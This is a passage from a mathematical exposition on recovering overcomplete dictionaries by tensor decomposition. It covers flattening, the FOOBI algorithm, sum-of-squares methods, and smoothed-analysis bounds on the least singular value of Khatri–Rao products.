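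3. Compute Tₐ T_b⁻¹ = U Dₐ D_b⁻¹ U⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are the uᵢ, and the eigenvalue of uᵢ is (a·wᵢ)/(b·wᵢ).
4. Compute the transpose of T_b⁻¹ Tₐ, which equals V Dₐ D_b⁻¹ V⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are the vᵢ, with the same eigenvalues.
5. Pair each uᵢ with the vᵢ that has the same eigenvalue.
6. Solve T = Σᵢ uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ for the wᵢ. With the uᵢ and vᵢ known, this is an ordinary linear system.

The algorithm chooses a and b at random so that the eigenvalues in the third step are distinct. If two eigenvalues were equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors would also be an eigenvector, and the algorithm could not tell the true columns from the mixtures. When no two wᵢ are parallel, random weights make the eigenvalues distinct with probability 1. With noise, the eigenvalues must also be separated by more than the noise, so the error analysis needs a quantitative version of each condition. Suppose the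 condition numbers of U and V are at most κ, any two of the wᵢ differ by at least δ after scaling to length one, and all the vectors have bounded length. Bhaskara and colleagues show that the algorithm then finds each rank-one term to within ε, as long as the entries of E are at most ε times a fixed polynomial in 1/κ, 1/n and δ.

The algorithm fails when m > n, because U then has more columns than rows and so has no inverse. The product Tₐ T_b⁻¹ usually still exists, but it is an n-by-n matrix, so it cannot have m independent eigenvectors, and its eigenvectors need not be columns of U.

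The three arrows from the first section show how badly this can fail. For the tensor Σᵢ Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ and any unit vector a, the matrix Tₐ is 3/4 times a reflection of the plane. Multiplying the matrix for a by the inverse of the matrix for b gives a rotation through the angle between a and b. A rotation has no real eigenvectors unless its angle is a multiple of 180 degrees, so the algorithm returns nothing.

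### Flattening a fifth-order tensor

Merging indices, as in the last section, solves this problem. An order-5 tensor from the smoothed model becomes an order-3 tensor of size n² × n² × n,

T̂ = Σᵢ (Aᵢ⁽¹⁾⊗Aᵢ⁽²⁾) ⊗ (Aᵢ⁽³⁾⊗Aᵢ⁽⁴⁾) ⊗ Aᵢ⁽⁵⁾,

with exactly the same entries as before. This rearrangement is called *flattening*. The first two factors are now columns of Khatri–Rao products, so many more than n of them can be independent.

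For the three arrows, the merged factors are the vectors Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ, which are linearly independent. With weights a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 1, −1.37 and 0.37, which are all different, so the algorithm recovers each Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ. Each of these vectors, written as a 2-by-2 matrix, is the rank-one matrix AᵢAᵢᵀ, from which we can read off the arrow.

The number of columns m that flattening can handle depends on when the Khatri–Rao products have independent columns. In the worst case, Kruskal ranks only add, so the limit is 2n − 1 for dictionaries such as the pair of orthonormal bases in the last section. After a perturbation, the products' columns are robustly independent with high probability for m up to n²/2. For n = 100, the limit rises from 199 columns to 5,000. Proving robust independence is the main technical work in the 2013 paper and the subject of the next section.

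A tensor of any constant order ℓ can be flattened in the same way, into two groups of ⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋ indices and a third group with the one or two that remain. The main theorem of Bhaskara and colleagues covers every tensor in the smoothed model with

m ≤ ½ n^⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋.

If the entries of E are at most ε(ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) for some ε below 1, the algorithm recovers every rank-one term to within ε. It runs in time n^(C·3^ℓ) for a constant C and succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−C n^(1/3^ℓ)).

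All of these bounds are polynomial because ℓ is fixed, but their numerical values are useless in practice. At ℓ = 5, the exponent 3^ℓ is 243. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the theorem allows an error of about 10⁻⁹⁷² in each entry. Reaching that accuracy would take around 10¹⁹⁴⁴ samples. The bound on the failure probability is also weak, since n^(1/243) is only about 1.03 when n is 4,096.

These exponents come from an induction that covers every ℓ at once, which the fifth-order case does not need. Its merged factors are products of only two matrices, and a separate theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on their least singular value of ρ² divided by a fixed power of n, with failure probability at most exp(−√n), or about 10⁻²⁸ at n = 4,096. The theorem does not specify the power of n, so even this bound does not determine how many samples a user would need.

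Because ⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋ rounds down, orders 3 and 4 both give a limit of n/2 components, which is not overcomplete, and order 6 allows no more components than order 5. If the coefficients in a dictionary model are symmetric about zero, all the odd moments vanish. A learner who relies on flattening then needs the sixth moment, even though the fourth is the first that might carry enough information.

### Searching for rank-one matrices in fourth-order tensors

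The FOOBI algorithm (fourth-order-only blind identification), which grew out of work by Cardoso in 1991, uses the fourth moment more efficiently. Its input is T = Σᵢ Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ. Grouping the indices in pairs turns T into an n²-by-n² matrix equal to UUᵀ, where U = A⊙A has columns Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ.

An eigendecomposition of this matrix gives some H with HHᵀ = UUᵀ, so U = HQ for some rotation Q. This is the rotation problem again, and for a general U we could not find Q. But here each column of U, written as an n-by-n matrix, is AᵢAᵢᵀ and has rank one, while most linear combinations of the columns have higher rank. FOOBI therefore looks for the rank-one matrices in the space that the columns of H span.

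A small overcomplete example shows why this can work. Let n = 3, and let the dictionary consist of the three coordinate vectors and (1, 1, 1)/√3. The span of their outer products aaᵀ consists of the matrices D + cJ, where D is diagonal and J is the matrix of ones. A matrix has rank at most one only if all its 2-by-2 minors are zero. The minor from rows 1 and 2 and columns 2 and 3 is −c times the second diagonal entry of D, and similar minors give the same product, up to sign, for the other two entries. So if c is not zero, D must be zero, and the matrix is a multiple of J. If c is zero, D can have at most one nonzero entry. The only rank-one matrices in the span are therefore multiples of the four that come from the dictionary.

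The general condition concerns the vectors

bᵢⱼ = Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ − Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ, for i ≠ j.

If the tensors bᵢⱼ = Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ − Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ with i ≠ j are linearly independent, the only rank-one matrices xxᵀ in the span of the AᵢAᵢᵀ are multiples of the AᵢAᵢᵀ themselves. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) give a short proof in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*. Suppose x⊗x = Σᵢ αᵢ Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ. Then x⊗x⊗x⊗x is the sum of αᵢαⱼ Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ over all i and j. Swapping the second and third indices leaves x⊗x⊗x⊗x unchanged, so it is also the sum of αᵢαⱼ Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ. Subtracting the two sums gives Σ αᵢαⱼ bᵢⱼ = 0 over i ≠ j, since the terms with i = j cancel. By independence, αᵢαⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j, so at most one αᵢ is nonzero.

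The condition fails for the three arrows because the matrices AᵢAᵢᵀ span all symmetric 2-by-2 matrices, so xxᵀ is in the span for every x. It has to fail, since the arrows' fourth moments do not determine them.

A combination Σⱼ αⱼHⱼ has rank at most one when all its 2 × 2 minors vanish, which gives a system of quadratic equations in the αⱼ. Such systems are generally hard to solve. Cardoso replaced each product αᵢαⱼ with an independent unknown Wᵢⱼ, which makes the system linear, with n⁴ equations in m² unknowns. If the independence condition holds in the form this system needs, the symmetric solutions are exactly the matrices QDQᵀ with D diagonal, even though such a replacement usually introduces many false solutions. A random symmetric solution has distinct eigenvalues with probability 1, so its eigenvectors give Q. Then U = HQ, and each column of U gives one column of A.

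The original claim was that this works for generic dictionaries with up to n(n+1)/2 columns. According to Dastidar and colleagues, Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan found an error in the proof in 2023 and gave a correct proof for up to (n−1)²/4 columns. In 2025, Dastidar and colleagues raised the bound to (n−2)²/2, which restores the original claim to leading order for exact input.

#### Making the fourth-order method robust

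Noise causes more trouble for FOOBI than for simultaneous diagonalisation. The coefficients of the linear system are nonlinear functions of the eigenvectors of UUᵀ. When two eigenvalues are close together, a tiny error in the matrix can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. Nobody knows how to prove that perturbing the dictionary keeps the eigenvalues of UUᵀ apart, so a small error in T may produce a very different linear system.

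Ma and colleagues use only the space spanned by the eigenvectors, which is stable, rather than the eigenvectors themselves. They look for vectors x such that x⊗x lies close to the estimated space. The columns could be recovered from the moments of a probability distribution over all such x, but computing one is intractable. They instead compute a *pseudo-distribution*, which assigns values to the moments up to some degree. These values need not come from an actual distribution, but they must give the square of every polynomial of low enough degree a nonnegative average. Finding such values is a sum-of-squares relaxation, which can be solved in polynomial time.

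A pseudo-distribution may not correspond to any real distribution, but it still satisfies every inequality that has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof. The argument about the vectors bᵢⱼ can be turned into such a proof, which shows that Σ αᵢ²αⱼ² over pairs i ≠ j is small. The pseudo-distribution therefore behaves as if it were concentrated near the true columns.

Finally, Ma and colleagues extract the columns with a form of Jennrich's method. They contract the pseudo-moments with a random vector and take the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix. This eigenvector is close to one of the components with at least inverse-polynomial probability, so the algorithm repeats the step until it has found them all. They also have to bound the largest eigenvalue of the second pseudo-moments. Otherwise, the pseudo-distribution could favor an arbitrary direction that the data do not support, and that direction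 would dominate the matrix.

Their error bound makes the dependence on the dictionary explicit. Let E be the input error, measured by its largest singular value as an n²-by-n² matrix. Let σ₁ and σₘ be the largest and m-th largest singular values of UUᵀ, and let s be the least singular value of the matrix whose columns are the bᵢⱼ. The relative error in each recovered column is then at most a constant times κ‖E‖/σₘ, where

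κ = (σ₁/σₘ)^1.5 + σ₁^2.5 / (s² σₘ^0.5).

For orthonormal columns, κ is 1.5 in every dimension, so the method can tolerate an error that does not shrink as n grows. For perturbed columns, Ma and colleagues prove that κ is at most a polynomial in n and 1/ρ when m ≤ n²/10, except with exponentially small probability. No earlier robust guarantee covered fourth moments of perturbed vectors, even at m = n^1.01.

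Two years later, Bhaskara and colleagues showed that FOOBI itself is robust, without a sum-of-squares program. Noise may well replace H with something close to HP for an unknown rotation P, which changes the linear system completely. But the system's solutions turn by the opposite rotation, so the two rotations cancel when the algorithm multiplies the new H by the new Q, and the columns of U come out nearly the same. The proof requires E to be below a power of ε divided by a power of the two relevant condition numbers, with both exponents around 8.

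They also extended the algorithm to every even order. For a tensor of order 2ℓ, the matrix is nˡ by nˡ, and the algorithm searches its column space for tensors of the form x⊗x⊗…⊗x. It recovers a perturbed dictionary when m ≤ δnˡ for some δ below 1/ℓ², with a failure probability exponentially small in n. Flattening such a tensor only works up to m = ½n^(ℓ−1), so the new limit is higher by a factor of order n. At ℓ = 2 it is just under n²/4, which is better than n²/10 but still half of what Dastidar and colleagues prove for exact generic tensors. They list extending the noise analysis of their search to tensor decomposition as an open problem.

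### Third-order tensors

No comparable guarantee exists for perturbed third-order tensors. Ma and colleagues described this case as an open problem in 2016, even for m = n^1.01 components. Kothari and colleagues' algorithm can decompose third-order tensors with nearly 2n generic components, but they give no noise analysis.

If the columns are independent random unit vectors, Ma and colleagues can decompose a third-order tensor with m up to n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, in polynomial time and with some noise. An earlier algorithm by Ge and Ma took somewhat more than polynomial time over the same range. The polynomial-time algorithm finds a pseudo-distribution that agrees with the third-order tensor and uses its pseudo-moments of order 6 in place of the true sixth moments. Merging their indices in pairs gives a third-order tensor with components Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ, which simultaneous diagonalisation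 can then decompose.

This works because random vectors in high dimension are almost orthogonal, and the vectors Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ are even closer to orthogonal once the algorithm removes the one direction they all share. But the columns of a slightly perturbed dictionary can be far from orthogonal, and then the sixth pseudo-moments need not match the true ones.

The table lists the limits for robust recovery, along with the size of the tensor when n = 4,096.

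| Order | Columns | Limit on m | Method | Entries at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independent and well conditioned | n | Simultaneous diagonalisation | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | Random | About n^1.5 | Sum of squares (Ma and colleagues) | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | Perturbed | n²/10 | Sum of squares (Ma and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | Perturbed | Just under n²/4 | FOOBI (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
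| 5 | Perturbed | n²/2 | Flattening (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | Perturbed | Just under n³/9 | Generalised FOOBI (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018) | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

### Getting the tensor from data, and what it costs

All these theorems start from a tensor that is a sum of m rank-one terms plus a small error. When several columns are active at once, the fourth moment of y = Ax also contains cross terms such as Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ, weighted by the average of xᵢ²xⱼ². These are too large to treat as error in the smoothed theorems. If the coefficients are independent, subtracting a suitable combination of second moments removes the cross terms, which is the basis of independent component analysis.

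Another theorem of Ma and colleagues keeps the cross terms. It uses moments of a higher even order ℓ, in which the cross terms are relatively weaker, and an algorithm that tolerates a constant amount of error. The coefficients need not be independent, but the average of xᵢ^ℓ must be 1, the average of xᵢ^(ℓ/2) xⱼ^(ℓ/2) must be at most a small constant τ, and any product that includes a coefficient raised to an odd power must average to zero. When k columns are active and every support of that size is equally likely, τ is about k/m, so the theorem allows a small constant fraction of all columns to be active at once. It requires no perturbation, only a bound σ on the largest singular value of A. However, recovering columns to within about √η requires ℓ of order (log σ)/η and n^O(ℓ) samples and time, so high accuracy requires a very large number of samples and a very long running time.

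Even the fourth moment requires a lot of memory at the scale of a language model. Activations commonly have 4,096 dimensions, which gives the tensor 4,096⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes up 1.1 petabytes. Symmetry reduces the number of distinct entries by a factor of nearly 24, to about 47 terabytes. The third moment would take 275 gigabytes before using symmetry, which a large server can hold in memory, but the smoothed guarantee for overcomplete dictionaries does not cover third-order tensors.

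The limit on the number of columns is not the obstacle at fourth order. For n = 4,096 dimensions, the limit of n²/10 is about 1.7 million columns, while a dictionary with eight times as many columns as dimensions has 32,768.

We can avoid some of the storage because the first step of FOOBI only needs to multiply the n²-by-n² moment matrix by vectors. If we reshape such a vector into an n-by-n matrix M, its product with the moment matrix is the average of (yᵀMy)yyᵀ over the samples. Computing this takes a few times n² operations per sample and doesn't require storing the tensor. But the output of the first step, a matrix H with 32,768 columns of n² entries each, still takes up about 2.2 terabytes. The linear system that follows has more than 500 million unknowns even after we use symmetry. The sum-of-squares version is far less practical, because its proof uses polynomials of degree 8, and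 4,096 variables have about 2 × 10²⁴ distinct moments of that degree.

Faster algorithms exist for easier cases. Ma and colleagues decompose third-order tensors with orthogonal components in time n^(1+ω), where n^ω is the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. They also describe an algorithm by Hopkins, Schramm, Shi and Steurer that decomposes random third-order tensors with up to about n^(4/3) components in time that grows more slowly than the square of the input size. Both algorithms rely on the components being orthogonal or nearly orthogonal after some preprocessing, a property that a perturbed overcomplete dictionary may not have.

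## Why small perturbations make the Khatri–Rao product well conditioned

Flattening recovers an overcomplete dictionary from noisy moments only if the merged factors, which are Khatri–Rao products, have columns far from linearly dependent. An adversary can easily choose columns that violate this condition. Bhaskara and colleagues proved in 2013 that a small random perturbation almost always restores it, and later papers improved the bounds and simplified the proof.

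### The theorem

Let U and V be any n-by-m matrices with unit-length columns, and let Ũ and Ṽ be their ρ-perturbations. If m ≤ δn² for some constant δ below 1, the smallest singular value of Ũ⊙Ṽ is at least ρ² divided by a fixed power of n, except with probability at most exp(−√n). For a product of ℓ perturbed matrices with m ≤ δn^ℓ columns, the smallest singular value is at least (ρ/n)^(3^ℓ), except with probability at most exp(−δn^(1/3^ℓ)).

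There is no other condition on U and V, so the adversary may even set every column of both matrices to the same coordinate vector e₁. This choice shows why the bound has to shrink like ρ². A perturbed column is then

(e₁ + g)⊗(e₁ + h) = e₁⊗e₁ + e₁⊗h + g⊗e₁ + g⊗h.

When each column is written as an n-by-n matrix, its first three terms lie in the first row and first column, a space of 2n − 1 dimensions. Any 2n columns therefore have a combination in which the entries in that row and column cancel. This leaves only the part of the g⊗h terms outside that row and column, which has length about ρ². With ρ = 0.01, the least singular value is at most about 10⁻⁴.

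### Few random numbers behind many entries

Random matrix theory gives strong lower bounds on the least singular value when every entry has its own independent noise. A Khatri–Rao product has far less randomness. With n = 100 and m = 5,000, its 50 million entries depend on only a million random numbers, and the 10,000 entries in each column depend on just 200.

This defeats the usual proof, as Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues (2024) explain in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis*. To show that a matrix M shortens no unit vector α too much, the usual proof picks a finite *net* of test vectors that comes close to every unit vector, bounds the probability that Mα is short for each α in the net, and adds these bounds. A net in m dimensions has around exp(m) points, or exp(n²/4) when m = n²/4. But if α puts all its weight on one column, only the noise in that column matters, and the probability that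 Mα is short is around exp(−n). The sum is then far greater than 1, so it gives no useful bound on the probability that M shortens some unit vector too much.

### Leave-one-out distance

Bhaskara and colleagues instead measure how far each column lies from the span of all the others. The smallest of these distances is the *leave-one-out distance* d(M), and it satisfies

d(M)/√m ≤ σ_min(M) ≤ d(M),

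where σ_min is the least singular value. For the lower bound, take any unit vector α. Its largest entry αᵢ is at least 1/√m in absolute value. Dividing Mα by αᵢ gives column i plus some combination of the others, which has length at least d(M), so Mα has length at least d(M)/√m. For the upper bound, take the column closest to the span of the rest and subtract its projection onto that span. The result has length d(M), and its vector of coefficients has length at least 1, so rescaling that vector to length one can only shorten the result. In the three-arrow example from the first section, A⊙A has leave-one-out distance 0.95 and least singular value 0.87.

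The factor of √m does not matter in a polynomial bound, and we can now consider one column at a time. Column i is x̃⊗ỹ, where x̃ and ỹ are perturbed vectors. Their noise is independent of the other columns, so we can treat the span of those columns as fixed. This span has dimension less than δn², so its orthogonal complement W has dimension at least (1 − δ)n². The proof shows that, with high probability, x̃⊗ỹ has a non-negligible projection onto any fixed subspace this large. A union bound over all m columns completes the argument.

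W has to be large for the failure probability to be so small. Suppose W contained only the matrices that are zero outside the first row, a space of n dimensions. The projection of x̃⊗ỹ onto W would be x̃₁ times ỹ, so it would be tiny whenever the single number x̃₁ was tiny. If the adversary sets x₁ = 0, the probability of this shrinks only in proportion to the threshold.

### Choosing matrices that reveal fresh randomness

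The inner product of x̃⊗ỹ with a matrix M is x̃ᵀMỹ, so it is enough to find unit-length matrices M₁, …, M_r in W such that at least one x̃ᵀMⱼỹ is not tiny. Let Q be the r-by-n matrix with rows x̃ᵀMⱼ, so that the entries of Qỹ are these r numbers. Q depends on x̃ but not on ỹ. If at least r/2 singular values of Q are not tiny, the noise in ỹ noticeably changes Qỹ in r/2 independent directions. Qỹ is tiny only if its component in every one of these directions is tiny, and the probability of that is exponentially small in r.

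We still have to show that Q usually has this many good singular values. The entry of Q in row j and column c is the inner product of x̃ with column c of Mⱼ. If all of those columns were parallel, every entry of Q would depend on the same random number. So Bhaskara and colleagues choose the Mⱼ to form an *orthogonal system*. In about √n column positions, each column of each Mⱼ has a substantial component orthogonal to all the columns chosen before it. The noise in x̃ along that component is independent of the earlier entries, so each new entry of Q contains some fresh randomness.

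They build the system one column position at a time. Suppose W has dimension δ′n². Requiring s columns of a matrix to be zero uses up at most sn dimensions, so if s ≤ δ′n/2, at least half of W's dimensions are left. In some remaining position, the columns of the matrices that are left must span at least about δ′n/2 dimensions. They pick r perpendicular directions there, all perpendicular to the ones already used. Each direction comes from a matrix in W that is zero in the earlier positions, so adding that matrix to the corresponding Mⱼ leaves the earlier columns unchanged. They count only directions that W reaches with matrices of moderate norm, because rescaling the Mⱼ to norm one would otherwise shrink the useful columns to almost nothing.

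The columns have n entries, so at most n of them can be mutually perpendicular. The construction uses r matrices with s positions each, which take up rs directions, so rs can be at most n. The proof needs both r and s to be large, so it takes both to be around √n, which gives the failure probability of exp(−√n). Bhaskara and colleagues conjectured that the true rate was exp(−Ω(n)), meaning exponentially small in a constant times n, but their method could not prove it.

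### More than two factors

Bhaskara and colleagues prove the theorem for ℓ factors by using the noise in one factor to reduce an order-ℓ problem to one of order ℓ − 1, and then repeating this step. Repeating the two-factor theorem would not work, because applying it to Ũ⊙Ṽ and a third matrix would require independent noise in every entry of Ũ⊙Ṽ, and the noise in those entries is not independent.

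With three factors, the matrices Mⱼ become n-by-n². Their columns still have only n entries, so the construction can control fewer than n of the n² column positions. Once the proof has used the first factor, the remaining subspace is too small relative to n² for the two-factor argument. The proof therefore uses only a small block of the coordinates, with sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_ℓ, where each size is at least the square of the product of all the later ones. For ℓ = 3 and n = 4,096, the block is about 4,096 by 16 by 4. The failure probability depends on the last size, so the bound weakens quickly as ℓ grows.

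### Why the failure probability matters

A much shorter proof works if we accept a larger probability of failure. The squared length of the projection onto W is a polynomial of degree 2ℓ in Gaussian variables. By the Carbery–Wright inequality, a degree-d polynomial in Gaussian variables falls within ε of any given value, relative to the polynomial's typical size, with probability at most about ε^(1/d). For example, the square of a standard Gaussian variable falls below γ with probability about 0.8√γ. Applied to the projection, the inequality gives an inverse-polynomial lower bound on the singular value, with an inverse-polynomial probability of failure. Reducing that probability to exp(−n) would make the bound exponentially small.

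In their 2018 paper, Bhaskara and colleagues show why this is not good enough. Suppose σ_min is at least γ except with probability √γ, for every γ, and the algorithm takes time 1/σ_min. The time then exceeds T with probability up to about 1/√T. The expected time is the sum of these probabilities over all T, which can grow without limit. Even if the algorithm switches to a brute-force method that takes at most 2ⁿ steps, the sum can still reach about 2 · 2^(n/2). At n = 100, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps on average, mostly because of rare hard instances.

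Under the 2013 bound, hard instances are extremely rare, but the bound as stated doesn't limit how small the singular value can be on those instances. Bounding the expected running time also requires the probability that the singular value is below a threshold to keep falling quickly as the threshold decreases.

A long list of sufficiently different polynomials can behave this way, although a single polynomial can't. In 2018 Bhaskara and colleagues proved a version of Carbery–Wright for such lists. Let g be a list of polynomials of degree ℓ in n variables, and suppose the matrix of their coefficients has at least δn^ℓ singular values that are not small. Then the probability that g, evaluated at a perturbed point, comes within a distance proportional to ε of any given target is at most ε raised to a power proportional to δn, compared with 1/ℓ for one polynomial. They also show that the requirement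 on the singular values can't be relaxed much without reducing this exponent.

### Perturbations that flip bits

All of these results assume Gaussian noise. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a proof that also covers discrete noise and improves the bounds for Gaussian noise.

Their condition on the noise has two parameters, w and p. Given all the other coordinates of the perturbed vectors, the probability that a coordinate lies in any particular interval of length 2w must be at most p. Gaussian noise satisfies this for every w, with p at most √n·w/ρ. Suppose the adversary instead picks vectors of zeros and ones, and each bit then flips independently with probability q ≤ 1/2. An open interval of length 1 contains at most one of 0 and 1, so the condition holds with w = 1/2 and p = 1 − q.

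If the condition holds and m ≤ (cn)^ℓ for some c below 1, the least singular value of the ℓ-fold Khatri–Rao product is at least (w/n)^ℓ, except with probability at most n^(2ℓ) p^((1−c)n).

The proof also starts from leave-one-out distance, but it replaces the orthogonal system with Gaussian elimination. When ℓ = 1, the columns are the perturbed vectors themselves. Let χ be one column and W the space orthogonal to the others. Elimination produces at least (1 − c)n vectors T₁, T₂, … in W. After reordering the coordinates, each Tᵢ has a 1 in position i, zeros before it, and no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. We reveal the coordinates of χ from last to first. Once all coordinates after the i-th are known, Tᵢ·χ is χᵢ plus a known number, so it lies within w of zero with probability at most p. The probability that this happens for every i is at most p^((1−c)n). Otherwise, some Tᵢ·χ is at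 least w in absolute value. Since Tᵢ has length at most √n, χ is at least w/√n away from the span of the other columns.

For larger ℓ, Anari and colleagues organise the elimination as a tree, which they call an *echelon tree*, with one level for each factor. Every node above the bottom level has at least (1 − c)n children. They fix the factors one at a time, starting with the last, and apply the argument for ℓ = 1 at every node in the level above. Each factor multiplies the bound by w, so the exponent is ℓ instead of 3^ℓ.

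The improvement is large even for two factors. For n = 4,096, ρ = 0.01 and n²/2 columns, choosing w so that p = 1/2 gives a least singular value of at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, with a failure probability below 10⁻³⁴⁶. The general 2013 formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹. But even the better bound is far below the 10⁻⁴ from the example with identical columns, and a linear system with a least singular value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ could need 10³⁰ times as many samples as a well-conditioned one. The worst case for a real adversary lies between 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

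The new bound also solves the problem of expected running time. With Gaussian noise we can choose any w, and halving it divides the bound on the failure probability by 2^((1−c)n) but divides the lower bound on the singular value by only 2^ℓ. The probability that 1/σ_min is very large therefore falls so quickly that, for large enough n, the average of any fixed power of 1/σ_min is polynomial in n and 1/ρ.

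#### How many bits have to flip

A generic uniqueness theorem does not guarantee uniqueness when the columns contain only zeros and ones, because the finite set of all such columns has measure zero.

In the bit-flip model, the failure probability becomes small once the expected number of flips per vector, qn, is a sufficiently large multiple of log n. For two factors with n = 4,096 and n²/2 columns, the bound on this probability drops below 1 at around 112 flips per vector, or 2.7% of the bits.

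A fixed number of flips per vector would not be enough. Suppose all m vectors start out identical and one bit in each flips on average. About 37% of the vectors then have no flips and remain identical. To leave fewer than one unchanged vector on average, the expected number of flips per vector has to be at least about log m, which is of order log n when m is a power of n.

#### Assemblies of neurons

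Anari and colleagues developed this model for a problem in neuroscience. An *assembly* is a large set of neurons that fire together when someone perceives or imagines a particular thing. Experiments suggest that assemblies overlap more when the things they represent are associated. For instance, a neuron that fires for the Eiffel Tower but not for Barack Obama may start firing for Obama after the person sees a picture of him in front of the tower.

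Suppose there are n assemblies of neurons, and experimenters can measure how many neurons any ℓ of them share. They want the full Venn diagram, which gives the number of neurons in every combination of assemblies. Neurons that belong to exactly the same assemblies form a class, and each class has a vector of n zeros and ones that records its memberships. The measured overlaps are the entries of the sum of these vectors' ℓ-fold tensor powers, each weighted by the size of its class. Decomposing this tensor gives the classes, so their vectors correspond to the dictionary columns.

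Pairwise overlaps alone can be ambiguous. Suppose one brain has three neurons, each belonging to a different pair of three assemblies. Another has one neuron that belongs to all three assemblies and three more that each belong to a different one. In both brains, every assembly has two neurons and every pair of assemblies shares one. The brains differ only in the triple overlap, which is empty in the first and contains one neuron in the second.

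Anari and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm recovers the whole diagram if the memberships have been randomly perturbed and the number of measurements is polynomially larger than the number of classes. The measurements may contain inverse-polynomial error. Since every entry is 0 or 1, rounding an approximate answer gives the exact one. They think such random changes probably occur naturally in the brain, but this is an assumption of the model that they did not test.

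### When the factors share their noise

The theorems so far perturb each factor separately, but the moment tensors of a dictionary repeat the same perturbed column, as in x̃⊗x̃. This difference can matter. If M is antisymmetric, meaning Mᵀ = −M, then xᵀMx = 0 for every x, so x̃⊗x̃ has no projection onto the antisymmetric matrices, however much noise we add. These matrices make up almost half of the dimensions.

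Splitting the coordinates into ℓ blocks makes the noise independent again, but it lowers the maximum number of columns to (n/ℓ)^ℓ. The symmetric tensors of order ℓ have about n^ℓ/ℓ! dimensions, so splitting lowers this maximum by a factor of 2 for ℓ = 2, 4.5 for ℓ = 3 and 10.7 for ℓ = 4.

*Decoupling* avoids most of this loss by comparing the repeated vector with a pair of independent ones. For ℓ = 2 the idea fits in a few lines. Let x̃ and x̃′ be two independent perturbations of the same x, and let M be symmetric. Then

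x̃ᵀMx̃ − x̃′ᵀMx̃′ = (x̃ + x̃′)ᵀM(x̃ − x̃′).

The sum and the difference of two independent Gaussian vectors with the same variances are independent, so the right-hand side involves two separately perturbed vectors. If x̃ᵀMx̃ is tiny with probability P, then both terms on the left are tiny with probability P², in which case the right-hand side is tiny too. P is therefore at most the square root of a probability that the earlier theorems bound. The same argument works for many matrices M at once. For general ℓ, the 2018 proof combines decoupling with an inequality showing that certain events are positively correlated.

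The resulting theorem allows the number of columns to be up to (1 − δ) times the dimension of the space of symmetric tensors, for any fixed δ above 0, with a failure probability exponentially small in δn. This confirms the rate that Bhaskara and colleagues conjectured in 2013. For n = 4,096 and ℓ = 2, the space of symmetric tensors has about 8.4 million dimensions.

#### Columns that appear in several places

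The fourth-order algorithms have another kind of dependence, because their condition concerns vectors built from products such as Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ, and each dictionary column Aᵢ appears in many of these products. When we leave out one product and fix the span of the rest, that span still depends on the noise in the product we left out.

The 2018 paper handles this by counting overlaps between products of ℓ vectors. Suppose another product differs from the chosen one in s positions and shares the other ℓ − s vectors. If we let the shared vectors vary freely, the resulting products span a subspace that does not depend on the noise in the chosen product. When the coordinates are split into blocks of n/ℓ, this subspace has dimension (n/ℓ)^(ℓ−s). The theorem requires the dimensions for all the other products to sum to at most c(n/ℓ)^ℓ, for a fixed c < 1. For the fourth-order products, this allows m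 to be a constant times n².

### Nets that adapt to the test vector

In 2024 Bhaskara and colleagues found a way to make the net argument work. The ordinary argument fails because of test vectors that concentrate on a few columns, but relatively small nets can cover those vectors. If α has k sizeable entries, Mα draws on the noise in k columns, and the probability that Mα is short falls to about exp(−kn), for k up to n. The paper calls this property *combination amplifies anticoncentration*. A net for vectors with only k nonzero entries needs roughly exp(k log m) points, so as k increases, the probability shrinks much faster than the net grows.

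However, α may have many entries just below the cutoff for "sizeable", and together they could cancel the contribution of the larger ones. If there are not too many, the net can include them. Otherwise, the proof repeats the argument with a lower cutoff. Each round multiplies the number of sizeable entries by at least m^β, where β is 1/2 for a Khatri–Rao product of two factors. The number can't exceed m, so the process stops after at most about 1/β rounds.

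For two factors, this gives another proof of the inverse-polynomial bound, for m up to a constant times n² and starting vectors of polynomial length. The probability of failure is at most exp(−n/192) plus the probability that the matrix has an unusually large norm. The term exp(−n/192) is smaller than exp(−√n) only when n is above about 37,000, so the improvement is mainly theoretical.

The table compares the bounds, with constants that depend only on ℓ left out.

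| Result | Noise | Number of columns | Least singular value | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013, two factors | Gaussian, separate for each factor | δn² | ρ² over a fixed power of n | exp(−√n) |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013, ℓ factors | Gaussian, separate for each factor | δn^ℓ | (ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) | exp(−δn^(1/3^ℓ)) |
| Anari and colleagues, ℓ factors | Any that meets the interval condition | (cn)^ℓ | (w/n)^ℓ | n^(2ℓ) p^((1−c)n) |
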